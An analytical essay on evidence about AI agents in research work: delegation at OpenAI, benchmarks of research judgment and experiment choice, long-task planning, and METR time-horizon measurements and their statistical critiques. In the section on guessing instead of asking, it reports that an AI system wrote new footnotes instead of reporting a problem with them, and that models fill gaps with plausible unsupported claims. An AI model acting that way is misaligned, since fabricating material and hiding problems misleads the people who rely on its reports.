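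By mid-August, agents in the research organization were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human labor. Their output grew in every category of work between January and August. Long Yue of Wallstreetcn, a Chinese financial news site, reports that the largest increases in daily output per researcher were 198,200 tokens for research and infrastructure code, 158,800 for technical help and review, and 133,100 for launching, monitoring and debugging runs. High-level planning, such as deciding what to do or whether to continue or stop, remained a very small fraction of what the agents wrote.

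The low share is weak evidence that agents can't plan, because tokens measure length, not importance. A decision to stop an experiment fits in a sentence. A one-page research plan might take 700 tokens, which is less than half a percent of the daily increase in code alone. An agent could choose every project in the building and barely raise the share. But an agent that weighed the options properly would probably write out a lot of reasoning, so a share this small also suggests that researchers seldom ask for plans.

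People may keep choosing research problems themselves for reasons unrelated to agents' ability. OpenAI states that people still set its research priorities, judge which ideas to pursue, and decide whether to scale up or pause a system. A company might keep those decisions in human hands even if agents made them well, since someone has to answer for the money and the risks. Much of what a planner needs to know also comes up in meetings and never gets written in a file that an agent can open. Researchers may also keep this work because they enjoy it more than debugging a cluster.

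Debugging is easier to hand over to a model than formulating a problem, because a crashed program comes with an error message and an obvious test of success. OpenAI reported in a post that attendance fell in 2026 at several of the office hours where its teams helped researchers with failing experiments, and that one team stopped holding them. In the same post, the company announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern". It defines this as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, so the definition doesn't cover formulating those tasks.

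There are also signs of inability. Over six months, more than half of the successful agent tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention, even though a researcher had already set the tasks. According to Newsroom America, OpenAI's follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), reports that its models did worse on real tasks from employees than on the easier, more checkable ones in METR's original set.

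To find out whether agents plan poorly or are just rarely asked to plan, a company could have agents draft plans for a random half of its projects and have researchers judge all the plans without knowing who wrote them. Epoch's and METR's tests come closest to this so far. In both, the models had to plan whether or not anyone would normally have delegated the work, and they fell short of what the staff would accept. So the low use at OpenAI probably reflects both a real weakness and a preference for keeping control, though the token counts don't show how much each contributes.

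### Guessing instead of asking

When a request leaves something out, the cheapest remedy is often a question to the person who made it. Whether to ask depends on how likely a guess is to be right and how much a wrong one would cost. If the model's best guess is right with probability p, a wrong guess wastes L days and asking costs c days of delay, then asking pays when

(1 − p) × L > c

Suppose a model is 80 percent sure that the battery company cares about its warranty bill. A wrong guess wastes 30 days in the laboratory, and a reply takes a day. Guessing therefore wastes an average of 0.2 × 30 = 6 days, longer than the wait for a reply, so the model should ask. If it is equally unsure about the color of a chart that takes ten minutes to redraw, it should draw the chart without asking. A wrong guess wastes more time when people give an agent more work, so a habit of guessing that did little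 harm in a chatbot can waste days in an agent that runs for a week.

The formula assumes that the model can estimate p, or at least detect when it is guessing. This is doubtful, because Claude Fable 5.1 often attempted questions it could not answer in Artificial Analysis's test of factual recall. Several failures in Epoch's tests fit the same pattern. In an article for Ho, Claude had to explain why forecasters had underestimated progress on Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark. It suggested that they had a weaker grasp of that field, but Ho could find no justification for this. ChatGPT Atlas had trouble with the footnotes and wrote new ones instead of reporting the problem.

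Such cases show that models sometimes fill a gap with something plausible, but not how often they do it or whether they would have asked if prompted to. OpenAI's count of interventions does not settle this either, because a researcher could have intervened to answer an agent's question or to stop it from going the wrong way.

Training is a more plausible cause than a missing tool. In an ordinary chat the model can simply write its question, and a function that passes a question to the user and returns the reply is about as simple as one that fetches the weather. Reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and software rewards its successes, has worked best in coding and mathematics, where a program can check the result. Those tasks are usually fully specified and nobody is available to answer questions, so a model gains nothing by asking and may lose its chance of a reward.

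A direct measurement would be fairly easy to build. An evaluator would take a complete brief, delete one requirement that changes the right answer, and record whether the model asks about it. The evaluator would then give the model the complete brief and count the questions it still asks. This second step is necessary because a model that asks about everything would score perfectly on the first, but its user would soon stop answering.

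## Judging which approach is promising

There can be several ways to answer even a clear question, and the battery laboratory doesn't have the resources to test all twenty explanations for the early failures. Research judgment is the ability to tell which questions, approaches and experiments are worth pursuing. It operates at two levels, which *TastyBench* (Mahajan et al., 2025) compares to picking a mountain and choosing how to climb it. The first is choosing a direction, such as looking for a fault in the factory rather than in the way customers charge their batteries. The second is designing the next experiment so that it distinguishes between the remaining explanations, and interpreting ambiguous results.

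### Why judgment multiplies computation

Suppose one direction in ten works and the only way to find out is to try. If each trial succeeds with probability p, the researcher always needs a first trial, needs a second with probability 1 − p, a third with probability (1 − p)², and so on. The average number of trials up to the first success is therefore

1 + (1 − p) + (1 − p)² + … = 1/p

Someone who chooses at random needs ten trials on average to find an approach that works. Someone who is right 30 percent of the time needs about 3.3, so better judgment helps the laboratory as much as tripling its computing power. It also reduces the chance of finding nothing in ten trials from 35 percent to 3 percent.

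Good judgment saves more trials when good directions are rarer. If half of them worked, even perfect judgment would only halve the number of trials. The formula also assumes a large supply of directions. With ten directions, one of which works, a random chooser who never repeats a trial needs 5.5 trials on average.

### Choosing between written proposals

Choosing a direction usually means comparing plans nobody has carried out yet. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether models can do this for AI safety research. The benchmark, which Anthropic released in August, contains 92 pairs of research proposals. For each pair, the model has to say which proposal an experienced researcher preferred.

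The study started with 93 proposals that full-time researchers had written for a four-month fellowship at Anthropic. Claude Opus 4.6 inferred a question that might have prompted each one, then wrote new proposals in answer to such questions. The final set had 45 questions with three proposals each. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety scored the proposals from 1 to 5 and stated their confidence, with four researchers assigned to each question. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Reading and discussion took about ten minutes per proposal in total.

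Before discussion, two researchers who independently compared the same two proposals preferred the same one 53 percent of the time, barely above the 50 percent expected by chance. Discussion alone did not help, since researchers from different discussion pairs agreed 49 percent of the time afterward. Agreement was clearly higher, at 68 percent, only for judgments that researchers made after discussion and with strong confidence.

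Baig and colleagues therefore built the benchmark from those confident judgments. They used only pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points, and let no proposal appear in more than ten pairs. To estimate human accuracy, they compared each label with scores from researchers who had not discussed the proposals with the person who supplied the label. Those scores favored the same proposal as the label 77 percent of the time. The figure was 83 percent on the 50 pairs where a single other researcher had scored both proposals, so 77 percent may slightly underestimate human accuracy.

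Claude Fable 5 did best of the 19 models, scoring 48 percent at low reasoning effort and 60 percent at the maximum. When it had to rate proposals one at a time, extra effort raised its score from 46 to 58 percent. No other model gained from extra effort in both formats.

With 92 pairs, the score of a model that guesses has a standard error of about 5 points. If all 19 models had guessed independently, the best would have scored close to 60 percent by luck, so Fable 5's result is weak evidence that it has any judgment of this kind. Its steady gain with effort is somewhat better evidence. The shortfall against people is better supported, because 17 points is roughly 2.5 standard errors. But the human figure comes from researchers who had discussed the proposals with a partner, while each model judged alone.

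Some of the shortfall comes from models dwelling on how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it. They did this even though they had the same instructions as the researchers, which said not to. When both proposals answered the same question, the question drove 42 percent of the models' written justifications, compared with 5 percent when the proposals answered different questions. Hiding the question raised accuracy on the 18 same-question pairs by 17 points.

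Baig and colleagues report in their summary that Fable 5 got 69 percent of the other 74 pairs right. If that figure and the overall 60 percent come from the same runs, it got only about four of the 18 same-question pairs right. Guessing would produce a score that low less than 2 percent of the time, so this looks like a consistent preference for the wrong thing, which should be easier to train away than a general lack of judgment.

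Swapping the order of the two proposals also changed a model's stated probability by up to 25 points. The models with the largest changes tended to score worst, even though the scoring averaged over both orders. Showing models examples of the researchers' earlier judgments had mixed effects. With both the instructions and the examples, Kimi K3's score rose from 59 to 66 percent, while Opus 5's fell from 51 to 41 percent. The models' justifications suggest that the examples didn't help reliably because models often used them to look up which techniques a particular researcher liked.

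How much would it matter if a laboratory used a 60 percent judge instead of a 77 percent one? Suppose again that one direction in ten works, and that the laboratory draws two at random and tries the one its judge prefers. Both work 1 percent of the time and exactly one works 18 percent of the time, so with pairwise accuracy a the chosen direction works with probability

0.01 + 0.18a

At 60 percent accuracy the success rate is 11.8 percent, or 8.5 trials per success, and at 77 percent accuracy it is 14.9 percent, or 6.7 trials. The better judge needs about a fifth fewer trials, and the saving would be larger if it chose among ten directions instead of two. This assumes that the proposals researchers prefer are the ones that would succeed, which TASTE cannot test because nobody carried out the proposals.

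### Choosing experiments with a score to aim at

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tests how well models choose experiments on a problem that someone else has already picked. The model under test describes an experiment in words, and a separate coding agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes and runs the code on a single H100, a chip for training AI models. The agent reports the result with a score, and the model proposes the next experiment. This continues until the experiments have used 40 hours of chip time or 120 hours have passed. Since every model works with the same coding agent, a better result should come from better choices of experiment.

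The eight tasks are secret to keep solutions out of training data, but Jaffe and Sherburn describe a task they decided not to use. The model gets about 5 billion tokens of raw web text in nine languages and must pick 500 million to train a small language model on. The score is the trained model's average error in predicting text, with each language weighted equally. The pool has 1.47 billion tokens of Chinese but only 12 million of Zulu, so giving every language an equal share means repeating each Zulu page four or five times. Repetition might help, or the small model might just memorize those pages. Removing cookie notices and spam might matter more than either effect. Forty hours is enough to test only some of these ideas.

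For comparison, Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. They paid the experts to read about the field for 4 to 16 hours first, and did not let them use AI to design experiments or interpret results. At least two experts attempted each task, with the same coding agent and budgets, and the best attempt became the standard.

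Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as that standard, typically needing about 17 hours of chip time to match what the best expert achieved in 40. The 95 percent confidence interval is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37, because there were only eight tasks and results varied greatly between them. The standard is strict because it compares the best of several human attempts with the model's average over six runs per task. The model's runs cost $282 on average, while the experts' cost $9,123, mostly in salaries.

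Efficiency doubled about every 14 months between 2023 and December 2025, and about every three months after that. The quality of the final results, measured by the score at the end of the 40 hours relative to the experts, doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration. The two trends are compatible because experiments bring diminishing returns. Suppose each doubling of chip time adds one point to the score. A model that is always one point ahead then reaches any given score in half the time, so a modest lead in quality appears as a large lead in efficiency. The three-month doubling therefore measures only how quickly models reach a score that experts also reach.

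Most of this progress comes from better weights, since the coding agent and the budgets stayed the same. More computation may help too. Jaffe and Sherburn made Opus 5 keep working between experiments until it had written at least 200,000 tokens or the running experiment ended. It became 1.38 times as efficient, though the confidence interval includes no gain. It also searched the literature more widely, wrote down numerical predictions and listed in advance the results that would make it abandon an experiment.

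Experts were still better at judging whether a result was meaningful. The strongest began by measuring how much the score varied between identical runs, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed, so it had no measure of this variation. It also bundled several training runs into one experiment, whereas people usually changed one thing at a time.

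A researcher who could predict every result would not need to run experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn gave models descriptions of 1,173 experiments from the earlier runs and asked them to predict the scores. Compared with a crude rule that assumes the next score will equal the last one, models have closed about half the gap between the rule's error and the minimum error that random variation allows. If the current slow and fairly steady trend continues, they would close 90 percent of the gap around October 2030. Opus 5.5's efficiency therefore does not depend on predicting results accurately, since it can run an experiment and react to the score.

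### How a model can pass one test and fail the other

Claude Opus 5 performed near chance on TASTE, but on four of the TasteVal tasks it was 1.12 times as efficient as the best expert, or about level given the uncertainty. Since the same model took both tests, the difference in results must come mainly from what the tests require, rather than from TasteVal using newer models.

| | TASTE | TasteVal |
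|---|---|---|
| The model chooses | The better of two research proposals | The next experiment on a fixed problem |
| Feedback | None | A score after each experiment |
| Standard of success | An experienced researcher's preference | A score on hidden data |
| Best model | Fable 5, 60 percent (researchers 77) | Opus 5.5, 2.3 times the best expert's efficiency |

Feedback is probably the most important of these differences. A model that gets a score within hours can start with a mediocre idea, see that it fails and try another, whereas a judge of proposals has one chance. Jaffe and Sherburn tested part of this by withholding the score on four tasks. The models knew there was a hidden score, but not how to calculate it. Opus 5's efficiency fell from 1.12 to 0.54 times the expert standard and Opus 4.5's from 0.14 to 0.057, so both lost more than half. With only four tasks, neither drop is statistically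 significant. The experts still had their scores, so the gap might have been smaller if those had been withheld too.

With no score available, both models built their own tests. Opus 5 often looked for public data similar to what it guessed the hidden data was like. Opus 4.5 mostly set aside part of its own training data, and the resulting tests often predicted the real score poorly. Deciding what to measure takes judgment, and Opus 5, the newer model, was better at it here.

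Choosing an experiment in TasteVal also differs in kind from choosing between research proposals. In TasteVal, the problem and the goal are fixed, so an experiment is useful if it improves the score. Someone comparing proposals also has to judge whether a workable plan is worth four months, which depends on whether the answer would matter and whether a technique that works on today's models would work on future ones. An experiment of a few hours can't settle those questions.

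TasteVal and TASTE also define success differently. TasteVal rewards any approach that scores well, even one that every expert would have advised against. TASTE gives a model no credit for picking the proposal that would have produced more if the researcher preferred the other one. Some of the 40 percent of choices that TASTE counts as errors could be of this kind, but there is no way to tell how many.

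Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a project that fits the same pattern. Claude agents studied whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. On the scoring scale, 0 percent means the strong model does only as well as its weak supervisor, and 100 percent means it does as well as it would after training on correct answers. Two human researchers reached about 23 percent in roughly a week. The agents designed all their own experiments and reached 97 percent in 800 hours of combined work, for about $18,000 in computation. However, people had chosen the problem and the scoring, and the agents' method did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

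Most research falls between the two tests. The battery laboratory's quick test with heated cells gives a score, but that score may mislead, like the tests Opus 4.5 made for itself. A model that is excellent at judging approaches from feedback would be most useful once the laboratory had a fast measurement it could trust.

### Replaying researchers' wrong turns

Another test of how well models choose a next step uses real research sessions. Anthropic collected sessions from January to March 2026 in which its researchers had worked with Claude on open-ended problems, such as finding out why a training run kept crashing. It picked 129 moments when the researcher had taken a detour, showed various models only the work up to that point, and asked what they would do next. A separate Claude model, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the tested model or the researcher had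 the better idea.

The judge preferred the next move suggested by Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, to the researcher's 51 percent of the time. For Mythos Preview, in April 2026, the figure was 64 percent. These results can't show that models have better judgment than researchers because, as Anthropic points out, it deliberately chose moments when the researcher had gone wrong. At 127 other moments, when the researcher's next move had been strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 percent of the time.

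The two sets together give a rough idea of what equality would take. If a share w of all decisions are wrong turns, the model wins overall at a rate of

0.64w + 0.20(1 − w)

This reaches 50 percent only when w is about 0.68, so Mythos Preview would have been the better guide on average only if researchers went wrong in more than two thirds of their decisions. That seems unlikely at a leading AI company. Anthropic gives the 20 percent for its models in general, so the threshold for Mythos Preview may differ. A model that could tell when a researcher was about to go wrong would be a valuable adviser even if it was worse on average. The test did not measure this ability, because Anthropic picked the moments afterward.

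The second set is also evidence that Claude, as the judge, didn't simply prefer suggestions in its own style, since the models should then have done well there too. But nobody carried out the models' suggestions, so the judge knew where the researcher's path had led and could only imagine where the alternative would have led. Because this weakness affects both models, the improvement from 51 to 64 percent is better evidence than either number alone. Anthropic still says people are better at choosing which problems matter, which results to trust and when to abandon an approach.

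### Judging arguments and predicting citations

Some research questions never produce a score. A November 2026 review by Kinniment and colleagues at METR included a task in which models rated philosophical arguments. The models performed worse than humans, according to Newsroom America. This is some of the most recent evidence that models fall short in judgment, in a subject where running code helps very little.

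In *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) argue that it is easier to agree on whether an argument is good than on whether its conclusion is true. Rating such arguments may therefore be feasible even though philosophers still disagree about free will after centuries. For example, an opponent of utilitarianism, the theory that the right action is the one with the best total outcome, can recognize a bad objection to it. They collected 951 critiques of short texts, and experts rated each one for such things as clarity, correctness, and how badly it damaged a central point.

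One text is an attempt to derive a moral conclusion from purely factual premises. Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie ought to marry Madeline; all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true; so Bertie ought to marry Madeline. One critique of it is that the first premise already contains an "ought". Three experts scored this critique 0, 0 and 0.05 out of 1, because a report of what somebody believes is purely factual. The moral claim is hidden in the second premise, and a critique that made this point received scores between 0.95 and 1. Claude Opus 4 rated the bad critique's strength at 0.9. Cooper and colleagues found it typical that the model reached a wrong conclusion without much reasoning.

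In tests, more capable models rated arguments better, but switching on a model's reasoning mode usually did not help. This may have changed with newer models, since Fable 5 did gain from extra effort on TASTE. The ratings also call for caution because Cooper rated 946 of the 951 critiques, so a model's score largely measures agreement with one person. Models can also pick up on superficial clues, since the long critiques that the experts wrote themselves were almost always strong.

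*TastyBench* used citations instead of expert opinion to measure how promising papers were. Mahajan and colleagues took 38 papers from early 2024 on training language models by reinforcement learning, and ranked them by how quickly they gathered citations. They then gave models a short description of each paper's main idea and asked them which of two papers would do better. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 were about equally ineffective, and longer summaries of the methods barely helped.

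Mahajan and colleagues concluded that these models did not have superhuman judgment, but did not conclude that the models were worse than people. They had no human scores for comparison, and they consider citation speed a flawed measure. Citations depend on an author's fame and on what is popular that year, and a description of the idea includes neither. All three models date from 2025, so the result is weak evidence about current ones.

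### Expert judgment or fashion

In TASTE, experts first agreed on which proposal was better 53 percent of the time, and agreement reached 77 percent only after discussion and heavy filtering. This leaves the benchmark open to the objection that a test of agreement with experts may measure only what is fashionable in their circle.

Low agreement does not mean that there is nothing to agree about. Suppose that one proposal in each pair really is better, and that each researcher independently identifies it with probability r. Two researchers agree when both are right or both are wrong, so they agree at a rate of

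r² + (1 − r)²

A rate of 53 percent corresponds to r = 0.62, which is well above chance for people who spent a few minutes on each proposal. A rate of 77 percent corresponds to r = 0.87. By the same reasoning, Fable 5's 60 percent agreement with such imperfect labels corresponds to a true accuracy of about 64 percent. Random label errors therefore make the gap between people and the model look like 17 points when it is about 23.

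This does not settle the objection, because researchers who share a fashion tend to make the same mistakes. All ten came from one fellowship program and one research center, and Baig and colleagues acknowledge that their views may not represent the field. Filtering for confidence could make the problem worse if people feel surest about what everyone around them believes. The discussions are less of a concern than they appear, since the 77 percent figure comes from comparing people who had not discussed the proposals with each other.

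Baig and colleagues also recorded the discussions and sorted the reasons for disagreement. In 17 percent of cases one researcher had misread the proposal, in 9 percent one did not know of relevant earlier work, and in 11 percent the text or the instructions were unclear. Another 23 percent were disagreements about facts nobody knew yet, such as how well a technique would generalize. Differences over how to weigh importance, novelty and practicality made up 21 percent. Fashion could easily influence the last two groups, but more than a third of the disagreements came from ordinary mistakes and ambiguities. Search might prevent some of these by turning up relevant earlier work.

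Their other defense is practical. If a model reliably predicted what experienced researchers would prefer, its predictions could replace some of their feedback, wherever those preferences came from. That is a good reason to build the benchmark, but relying on it means giving up the stronger claim that a high score would show good judgment.

Models can learn the preferences of a field. Gong, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Machines acquire scientific taste from institutional traces*, found that eleven leading models barely beat chance at sorting pitches for management research into four levels of quality. Models they trained further on journals' publication decisions did better than both the leading models and human experts. Language models can evidently acquire the missing ability, and in this study they did so through a change to their weights. But the test doesn't show whether the trained models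 recognize good research or have only learned what editors like.

TasteVal largely avoids the objection because its scores on hidden data do not depend on anyone's opinion, and because it leaves out the choice of problem, where fashion has the most influence. Testing that choice properly would require carrying out both proposals in each pair and comparing the results. TASTE's proposals were modeled on fellowship projects that last four months and may spend $15,000 a month on computation. At that rate, carrying out all 50 proposals in the benchmark would cost up to $3 million before salaries, and experts would still have to decide which results were worth having.

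## Planning and carrying through long tasks

Once the battery laboratory has settled on a suspected cause, such as moisture getting into the cells during assembly, checking it takes weeks. Someone has to match humidity records with production batches, build test cells in dry and damp air, and run hundreds of charging tests. A model doing this job has to make a plan, follow it, and revise it when a result undermines it. It can be good at one of these and bad at another. For example, it might write a sensible plan but lose track of it by the second week, or keep following the plan after the third test has made it pointless.

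### How small errors add up

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) reports that early agents seemed to struggle more with stringing actions together than with single actions. The arithmetic behind the Tower of Hanoi failures applies here too. If each step succeeds with probability p, all n steps succeed with probability pⁿ. At 99 percent per step, a 100-step task succeeds with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37.

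The picture changes if the model repairs some of its slips before they do damage. If it catches a share r of them, the probability of success becomes

[1 − (1 − p)(1 − r)]ⁿ

If a model has a 0.99 chance of getting each step right and repairs nine in ten of its errors, its chance of completing a 100-step task is 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 0.90. Without repairs, the chance is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37. With repairs, the model has about the same chance of completing a task ten times as long, because 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ is also about 0.37.

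Both formulas treat the steps as independent, but real errors cluster. A model that mixes up two batches of cells on the first day will get every later comparison wrong, and one that misunderstands the humidity sensor will fail at every step that depends on it.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* shows how strongly failures can cluster on particular tasks. On tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, an agent built on GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR normally runs an agent six times on each task. If each run had independently had an even chance of success, only about 3 percent of the tasks would have had the same result all six times, instead of two thirds. So most of GPT-5's failures were on tasks it could not do, and further attempts would not have helped much.

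### Choices that look good one at a time

A plan can also fail when no single step looks like a mistake. Suppose customers have returned twelve failed battery cells. Cutting one open shows the damage the same afternoon, so each time it looks like the most informative next step. After the twelfth, the laboratory has no intact cells left for the electrical test that would have shown whether moisture or a bad coating caused the failures.

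In *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) propose that language models fail at long tasks because step-by-step reasoning acts as a greedy policy, picking the action with the best immediate score at each step. For example, suppose cutting a battery cell open scores 5 now and leads nowhere, while charging it scores 1 but makes possible a later test worth 10. A greedy policy would cut the cell open.

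Wang and colleagues tested the idea on questions whose answers lie several links away in a network of facts. Every network contained a route to the answer, and nothing was hidden or random. The model, by default the small Llama 3.1 8B, chose its route in one of three ways. It took the best-looking next link, kept several partial routes at once (beam search), or simulated a few links ahead before choosing. Accuracy fell quickly with distance for the first two methods and more slowly for the third. The researchers also looked at traps, which are links that score well at first but lead to a poor region of the network. Both methods without lookahead often took a trap on the first move.

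The paper's best evidence comes from an experiment that controlled the first move. All three methods did equally well when forced to start with the correct move, and all three failed when forced to start with the trap. The damage therefore comes from the first choice rather than from a general decline over a long route.

Wang and colleagues also prove that, for any greedy way of scoring actions, there is a situation in which following it yields no reward while the best plan's reward is arbitrarily large. This is a worst-case proof, so it doesn't show how often such situations arise in real work. Equating reasoning with greedy choice is also debatable. A model that writes "if I cut all of these open, there will be none left to charge" is looking ahead, and current reasoning models can write thousands of words like this before they act. The study makes the mechanism plausible, but it used a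 small model from 2024, so it says little about how often the mechanism causes failures in the models of late 2026.

The paper's remedy is a scaffold called FLARE. It simulates sequences of actions, uses their outcomes to score the first move, commits to that move only, and then plans again. With FLARE, Llama 3.1 8B often beat GPT-4o when the latter used ordinary reasoning. A scaffold can evidently give a model foresight without changing its weights when simulation is easy, as it is in a network of facts. In the battery laboratory, researchers can't cut a cell open, look at the result and then undo the cut, so the model must predict the outcome itself. In Jaffe and Sherburn's tests, models still predicted the results of experiments rather poorly.

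### Useful tools left unused

*PlanBench-XL* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, June 2026) tests planning with far more tools than a model can read about at once. It has 327 questions about an invented retail business and 1,665 tools for looking up things like stock levels and refunds. To find a tool, the model searches by describing the information it has or needs, and gets up to 30 candidates. The questions don't state the intermediate steps, and each requires at least five tool calls.

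Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 77.1 percent of the questions correctly, DeepSeek-V4-Flash 63.1 percent, Gemini 3.5 Flash 52.2 percent and GPT-5.4 51.9 percent. The other six models scored much lower, with GPT-5.4-Mini at 3.1 percent. Small differences in reliability per call account for large differences in these scores. If a typical question requires seven calls, GPT-5.4's score corresponds to about 91 percent reliability per call and Gemini 3.1 Pro's to about 96 percent.

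Liu and colleagues then looked at where four of the models went wrong. They counted a tool call as progress if it produced new information needed for at least one valid route to the answer. In 72.4 percent of GPT-5.4's failures, the model made some progress, then made an unproductive call and never progressed again. Only 3.0 percent of the four models' failures included a return to a useful route. Liu and colleagues take this as a sign that models rarely recover, but the figure covers only failed runs, so it excludes any run in which a model went astray, recovered and answered correctly.

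In failed runs, 78.0 percent of the useless calls came after the search function had already returned at least one tool that would have moved the work forward. Models favored the tools they had found most recently, and in 44.7 percent of the cases where a useful tool was available, it came from more than two searches earlier. But forgetting can't be the whole explanation, because after a model had gone off course, a useful tool appeared again in recent search results in 42.5 percent of cases, and the model still often passed it over. Better search would do little for models that ignore useful results.

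In a harder version of the test, Liu and colleagues disabled tools so that models had to change their plans, but always left at least one route to the answer. With a single route left, GPT-5.4's accuracy fell to around 30 percent, and to 11.4 percent when that route was the longest one. Tools that failed silently did the most harm. A model can easily give up on a tool that returns "endpoint unavailable", but it has to notice for itself that a customer's refund status of "tuna" is wrong. In another experiment, whenever a model was about to stop with a wrong answer, a message told it to keep exploring. Most models gained less than 5 percentage points, even though the message was a strong hint that the answer was wrong.

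These results call for caution because OpenAI has released several stronger models since GPT-5.4, the test included no Claude model, and a limit of 8,192 tokens may have held back models that reason at length. The main results also compare models only with one another, so they don't show how a shop employee would have done with 1,665 unfamiliar tools.

### How METR measures long tasks

PlanBench-XL's agents got lost within a few dozen turns, while METR recorded agents finishing software tasks that take people hours or days. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced METR's measure, the time horizon. This is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes at a given success rate, usually 50 percent.

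METR pays experienced programmers to attempt each task and takes an average of their successful times (the geometric mean, which limits the influence of one very slow attempt). AI agents then attempt the same tasks with tools and a scaffold, and a program scores the results. For each agent, METR fits the curve

log[P / (1 − P)] = α − β log₂ t

where P is the probability of success on a task that takes a person time t, α reflects the agent's general ability, and β is how steeply its success falls each time the task doubles in length. When P is one half, the left side is zero, so the 50 percent horizon is

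t₅₀ = 2^(α/β)

METR's time horizon describes the difficulty of the task, not how long the agent runs. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A long task in METR's sense might be debugging a complex system in which each fix exposes another fault. A thousand separate one-hour problems would only count as a one-hour task repeated.

GPT-4's horizon was about 4 minutes and o3's was about 110 minutes. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, which came out two and a half months later. All these agents had tools, so most of the growth must come from better weights, although some comes from the scaffolds, which METR chooses to suit each model.

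By then METR was running out of hard tasks. The 95 percent confidence interval for Opus 4.6's time horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, and in May METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The November review by Kinniment and colleagues therefore uses a new set. Newsroom America reports that it adds more open-ended work and tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones. Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra have a time horizon of about a human work week, and that the horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

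At that pace the horizon grows about tenfold in a year. Cotra, who works at METR, had guessed in January that the best horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of 2026, with roughly a 20% chance that it would exceed 40 hours, about one work week.

### What the statistical critiques change

*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalyzes METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 models. METR assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes people makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian let that amount vary and found that 30-minute tasks are barely harder for models than 2-minute ones. Raising a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 therefore takes much less improvement than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

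The flat stretch affects the older part of the chart. Recent models are well beyond it, in a range where METR's assumption fits better, so the correction makes their progress look more impressive compared with earlier progress. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth, but their data end in May with Claude Mythos and so can't validate the new tasks.

Another weakness is that METR treats the human times as exact. For 29 percent of the older tasks, it had no valid measurement and used an expert's estimate instead. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), an analysis posted on the forum LessWrong in late November, included this uncertainty in the calculation. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation, but the horizons were less stable. Accounting for failed human attempts raised them by 28 to 47 percent, and a systematic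 error as large as the usual spread between people would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

METR's trend can be reliable even if the individual horizons are inaccurate, because an error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor c shifts the trend line without changing the doubling time. If the horizon doubles every D months, the shift is D × log₂ c months. With D = 3.6, even a large error of c = 2.3 would mean only that models reached a given horizon about 4.3 months earlier or later than METR's chart shows.

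An error that grew with task length would change the chart's slope. ErnestScribbler suggests that such an error could arise if stronger programmers attempted the harder tasks, though only METR has the data to test this. Their times would be shorter than an average programmer's, so the true growth would be faster than the chart shows. The two critiques therefore undermine any exact number of hours but not the finding of fast growth. Neither addresses whether METR's tasks resemble ordinary work.

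### The record from OpenAI's own projects

The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) summarizes the November results that OpenAI published on tasks its researchers give to coding agents. A task counted as a success if the agent finished it without anyone stepping in.

| Time a person would need | Finished without help, March 2026 | Finished without help, October 2026 |
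|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23 percent | 46 percent |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13 percent | 35 percent |

If independent slips caused the failures, doubling the length of a task would square the success rate, taking it from 46 percent to 21. The longer tasks actually succeeded 35 percent of the time. This may be partly because researchers hand over a long task only when it looks suitable. Success also varied greatly with the kind of work. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives 79 percent for monitoring training runs and 25 percent for writing the code that serves models to users. TechRadar's summary of an article by Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, treats the other 75 percent of the serving-code tasks as failures, but they include tasks that an agent finished after a person helped.

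Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that such data undercut forecasts based on METR's chart. He estimated recent models' horizons from their scores on Epoch's index of AI capabilities and compared them with the internal horizons that OpenAI and Google report. At 80 percent success, his estimates were 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's. For the best models of September 1, he estimates 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's figure of about 12 minutes. He adds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predict, and concludes that forecasts of imminent superintelligence need revising.

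As a rough check, METR's curve can be fitted to the four numbers in the table, with the two groups of tasks placed at 2.8 and 5.7 hours. The 80 percent horizon is then about 13 minutes in March and 16 in October, close to Naam's figure and hardly growing. But the 50 percent horizon rises from about 50 minutes to 2.2 hours, doubling every five months. Each curve rests on only two points, and the 80 percent values lie far below the shortest tasks in the table. Still, the same records appear to show both Naam's near-standstill at 80 percent success and growth not far from METR's trend at 50 percent.

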